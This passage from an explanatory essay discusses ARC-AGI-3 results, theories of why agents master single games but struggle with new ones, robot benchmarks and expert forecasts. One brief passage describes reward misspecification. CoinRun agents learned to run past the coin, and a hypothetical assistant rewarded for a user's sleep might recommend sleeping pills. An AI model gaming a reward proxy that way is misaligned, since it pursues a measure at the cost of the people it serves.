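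The foundation expected the distinction to blur as the best ideas from harnesses ended up inside the models. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique before companies made it part of how they train their models. Astra writes rules, simulators and plans unprompted, which fits that prediction.

### What pretraining and reasoning training each contribute

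Developers train language models in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents and code. Then, in *reinforcement learning on reasoning*, it works through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

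Pretraining and reasoning training could each help with an unfamiliar game, for reasons that are plausible rather than measured. Pretraining supplies the idea of a maze, the concept of a move counter and the code for breadth-first search. Reasoning training rewards habits like checking a guess against the evidence and giving up a plan that has failed.

The best evidence comes from the older static puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that for several years larger pretrained models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, and that even in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly there without step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, so pretraining alone was not enough. The foundation thinks reasoning training isn't enough by itself either, because reasoning models are reliable only where pretraining has given them plenty of knowledge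 and where their answers could be checked during training.

There seems to be no published experiment on ARC-AGI-3 that separates the effects of the two training stages. Successive models differ in both stages, and their developers disclose little about either. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" doesn't show that reasoning hardly matters, because that setting doesn't undo the training and the model can still think in its visible replies. Tufa Labs' remark about better underlying models doesn't separate the effects either, because those models had also been through both stages.

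A third possibility is that developers trained newer models on games that imitate ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues note that two of the models they tested came out after the benchmark, which may have given them an advantage. As with the static puzzles, keeping the test games secret doesn't rule out such training.

A cleaner test would compare two copies of one open model, saved before and after its reasoning training, on the private games in the same harness. A model that has only been pretrained often can't follow instructions about how to submit a move, so it would score zero for a reason unrelated to its ability to work out the game. Giving both copies the same brief training in the reply format would remove most of that problem.

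## What the gap implies for broadly capable agents

The main explanations for why agents master single games much more easily than they adapt to new ones were published before ARC-AGI-3 came out. The 2026 results therefore test each explanation against evidence that was not available when it was written.

### Skill that practice can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet observes that a program can become good at a task without any intelligence of its own. A developer can write the solution into it, or give it so much practice that it has already met something close to every situation it will face. We therefore can't infer much about a program from its skill unless we also know how much built-in knowledge and practice went into it. Chollet concludes that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, and that mastering Go through millions of games is weak evidence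 of it.

For a single task, the core of his definition is a ratio:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty, priors and experience are all measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalization difficulty is the part of that program that a learner could not get from the best solution to the training situations alone. Priors are the part the learner has at the start. Experience is the useful information it receives while learning, and any information it fails to absorb counts again when it next receives it.

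Suppose the generalization difficulty is 0.5 and two learners each start with priors of 0.1. Each learner's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first absorbs what it sees and needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. The second has to see the same things repeatedly and needs 4.9, so it scores 0.5/5 = 0.1. They end up equally skilled, but the first was ten times as efficient. Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions as a rough substitute for experience, and it limits its games to core knowledge to try to keep priors equal.

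Training Ataraxos to beat the best Stratego player cost a few thousand dollars. At that price, developers could give an agent many useful skills by training it on one task after another. But this only works for tasks that they can foresee and that have a fast, accurate simulator and a clear score. An agent that meets an unforeseen task has to learn it on the spot, usually without a million attempts.

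Chollet's point about Go has held up well. KataGo's losses to the ring attack and DQN's trouble with new traffic in Freeway are what one would expect of skill gained through practice. By his measure, though, language models improved enormously in 2026, since Astra needed less experience than people did on most levels. The denominator of that measure also includes priors, which remain unmeasured. A model that had trained on thousands of imitation games would start with much larger priors, and its low action count would overstate its efficiency.

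### Are models limited to what they already know?

In January, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued more specifically in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning language models could reliably automate a task if their training data covered its subject well and the task gave feedback that a computer could check. Beyond that, they thought, the models' reasoning was tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. They placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In April, *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the claim in slightly milder words.

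Five months later, Astra nearly got a perfect score on private games without being told their rules. If the claim means that models can reason only about rules much like those in their training data, this is strong evidence against it, because the private games mostly use mechanics that the public ones lack.

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible, but it doesn't explain why the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. In this version, the games are covered by the training data because they are made of walls, counters, moving objects and other things that models know a lot about, and finishing a level is feedback that a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3 therefore met both conditions from the start. To make the claim testable, someone would have to write down a definition of "covered by the training data" before seeing the scores.

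The remark about science fiction has held up less well. Faisal reports that ARC Prize, when announcing its 2026 results, cited OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematics does meet both conditions, since models are trained on a great deal of it and computers can check proofs, but a model could not have looked up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years.

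### Reward and experience

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence comes from maximizing reward. Their first premise is that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for collecting even a simple reward. A squirrel that only wants food has to recognize nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. Their second is that a good enough learner will acquire whatever abilities bring in more reward. It follows that designers don't need a separate goal for perception, memory or planning. AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and it discovered openings and tactics on its own.

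However, neither premise limits how long this takes. Silver and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which is what Chollet wants to measure. Reward can also fail to distinguish the right behavior from a wrong one. The CoinRun agents collected every reward available in training while learning to run past the coin.

A defender of the hypothesis could argue that CoinRun is a poor environment, and that in a richer one, with coins everywhere, an agent that ignored them would get less reward. Langosco and colleagues' results support this, since moving the coin in just 2% of levels made a large difference. XLand 2.0 is a better test because DeepMind built it to be rich. Reward did produce an agent there, AdA, that experimented and adapted, but it needed more than a century's worth of play and still never learned to push one object with another in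 the Spacer Tool task. The hypothesis could therefore be true without describing a practical way to build a general agent.

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that a model trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that developers are running out of good human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because an agent generates better data as it improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. They expect future agents to live in "streams of experience, rather than short snippets of interaction", and to learn from measurements of the world. A fitness assistant, for instance, might get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily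 steps.

This has partly happened, since reasoning training lets language models learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. But the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 were first trained on a vast amount of human text, and they learn about each game from a short interaction, without any change to their weights.

Rewards based on measurements are harder to get right than rewards based on the result of a Go game. An assistant rewarded for how long its user sleeps could recommend sleeping pills. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's feedback to adjust the reward, which should work when the user notices the problem.

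### Pretraining as the missing prior knowledge

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that reinforcement learning researchers had concentrated on algorithms and neglected what an agent knows before it starts. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people rely on such knowledge by changing the graphics of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize things like ladders and enemies. Players then needed more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from about two. An agent that starts from random weights begins every game unable to recognize such things. Books, websites and code contain much of the missing knowledge, so on this view pretraining supplies what agents like DQN lacked.

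Pretraining was not enough, because GPT-5.5 had plenty of it and scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Yao explains earlier failures of this kind by arguing that knowledge from text doesn't translate directly into moves in a game, so the model has to reason from one to the other and needs training to do that well. This explanation fits the order of events, but so would several others.

A more serious worry is that a model with so much knowledge may only appear to learn. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, raised this at a 2025 conference, in a talk summarized by AI Engineer. Claude was then playing Pokémon in public and had been stuck in one city for three days. Kamradt argued that even success would have been hard to interpret, because the model's training data already included material about Pokémon. GPT-5.6 Sol's results later illustrated the problem. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the model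 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, but it scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, partly because of its harness.

Recall is a much less plausible explanation for Astra's score on private games, though even these are partly familiar. In an interview on MLST, a podcast that Tufa Labs sponsors, the Tufa team discussed how a model draws on prior knowledge as soon as it recognizes a maze. This means models don't learn these games from nothing, but neither do human players, who recognize mazes too.

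Results from very small networks fit the pretraining view less well. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for each static puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, according to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score of 24.03%.

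So some abstract reasoning needs no knowledge from text, but these networks still have some prior knowledge built in. CompressARC, for example, was hand-designed to treat a puzzle and a recolored copy of it as the same problem. Static puzzles also don't require the solver to explore or to guess what counts as winning, and general knowledge seems most useful for those parts of an unfamiliar game.

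### What experts expected in 2016

Forecasts are another check because they show what researchers believed before they knew the answer. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and asked when AI would reach particular milestones, including several in games. Each date below is 2016 plus the median number of years the researchers predicted.

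| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Agents were still far below people in a 2023 study |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Programs beat professionals in 2017 and 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank in 2019, below the best professionals |
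| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | BBF beat a practiced tester on 12 of 26 games after two hours |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in 2020 |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after 10 minutes | 2028 | Models matched people on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games in 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they have had | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games |

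Each question went to only a fraction of the respondents, so the exact years don't mean much, but their order is more informative. Respondents thought new levels of Angry Birds would be the easiest milestone in the table. Players launch birds at piles of blocks, and a new level changes the blocks but not the physics. Yet Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2023) found in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* that every agent they tested in Angry Birds fell far short of people, and that the learning agents failed to generalize broadly. Agents mastered all the Atari games, where they could practice without limit, about five years earlier than respondents had predicted.

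In 2016, researchers underestimated both what unlimited practice could do and how hard even a small change in the environment would be. They were also too cautious about random computer games, at least for turn-based puzzles. The survey's question included difficult games and did not exclude fast ones, so ARC-AGI-3 satisfies only part of it.

ARC Prize's forecast was no better, despite covering a much shorter period. It expected before ARC-AGI-3 launched that AI would keep needing far more actions than people, and was proved wrong within six months. Its co-founder Mike Knoop made a broader prediction in March, reported by TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show. He thought ARC-AGI-1 had signaled the arrival of reasoning models and ARC-AGI-2 that of useful coding agents, and that progress on ARC-AGI-3 would likely show that agents could work effectively in open-ended domains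 they had never seen. Checking this prediction requires less tidy tests than ARC-AGI-3.

### When the world does not wait

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based, respond the same way every time, and have a definite end. ARC Prize made them turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes, and it acknowledges that this design gives the benchmark "a tightly bounded scope and format".

*VideoGameBench* (2025), by Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, tested how time pressure affects models playing popular games from the 1990s. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% of an easier version that paused the game while the model chose its next action. Slow responses therefore hurt its performance, but it still failed to complete nearly all of the benchmark without time pressure. Those scores are a year and a half old and are weak evidence about current models.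 By contrast, the Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished Minecraft in 2026 did so in real time. They wrote thousands of programs to control their characters, which is one way for a model that responds slowly to act quickly.

Robots provide more recent evidence. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practices each task five times. It then faces new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it has written. There are ten new scenes per task or ten in all, depending on how one counts.

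The published total of 100 test episodes works out at ten for each task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of them.

The models have to apply what they learned in practice to new scenes, so this comes closer to testing adaptation than a demonstration of one polished skill would. They also get only five practice episodes, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. But with only 100 test episodes, luck could easily move the result by ten percentage points in either direction, and simulated robots don't have hardware problems such as worn joints or slipping cables.

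Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The researchers in Grace's survey had expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022.

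Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such benchmarks. General language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. This is good evidence for the value of broad pretraining. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow. Playground calculates that at the current pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

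### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can solve a hard problem once and still be unreliable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 elementary questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the study checked whether 18 models answered correctly across both the variants and repeated attempts.

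The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be consistent to get credit for a family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The drop was far larger for some of the smaller models, up to 80 percentage points between solving a family at least sometimes and solving it every time.

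These rates exaggerate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues began with questions that at least one model had got wrong. But they help explain how the same model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and miscount mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can read the grid as text, cell by cell. It also sees the result of every move, so it can notice a mistake and correct it. It has no such chance on an exam question, and neither does a robot that drops a glass.

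### Saturation and the next test

When Astra came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but repeated its statement at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A few dozen puzzle games test only a small part of those skills.

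ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize also wants to find ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

The foundation has always said that the target would move whenever a model hit it, because the series is supposed to measure whatever gap is left. Chollet gave a stopping point in December 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. The first three versions of ARC-AGI all used tasks of that kind. A test of invention may not qualify, since most people would struggle to produce an original idea in a 90-minute session. Counting mugs and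 unfolding T-shirts are much better examples, and as of late 2026 the best models still can't do either reliably.
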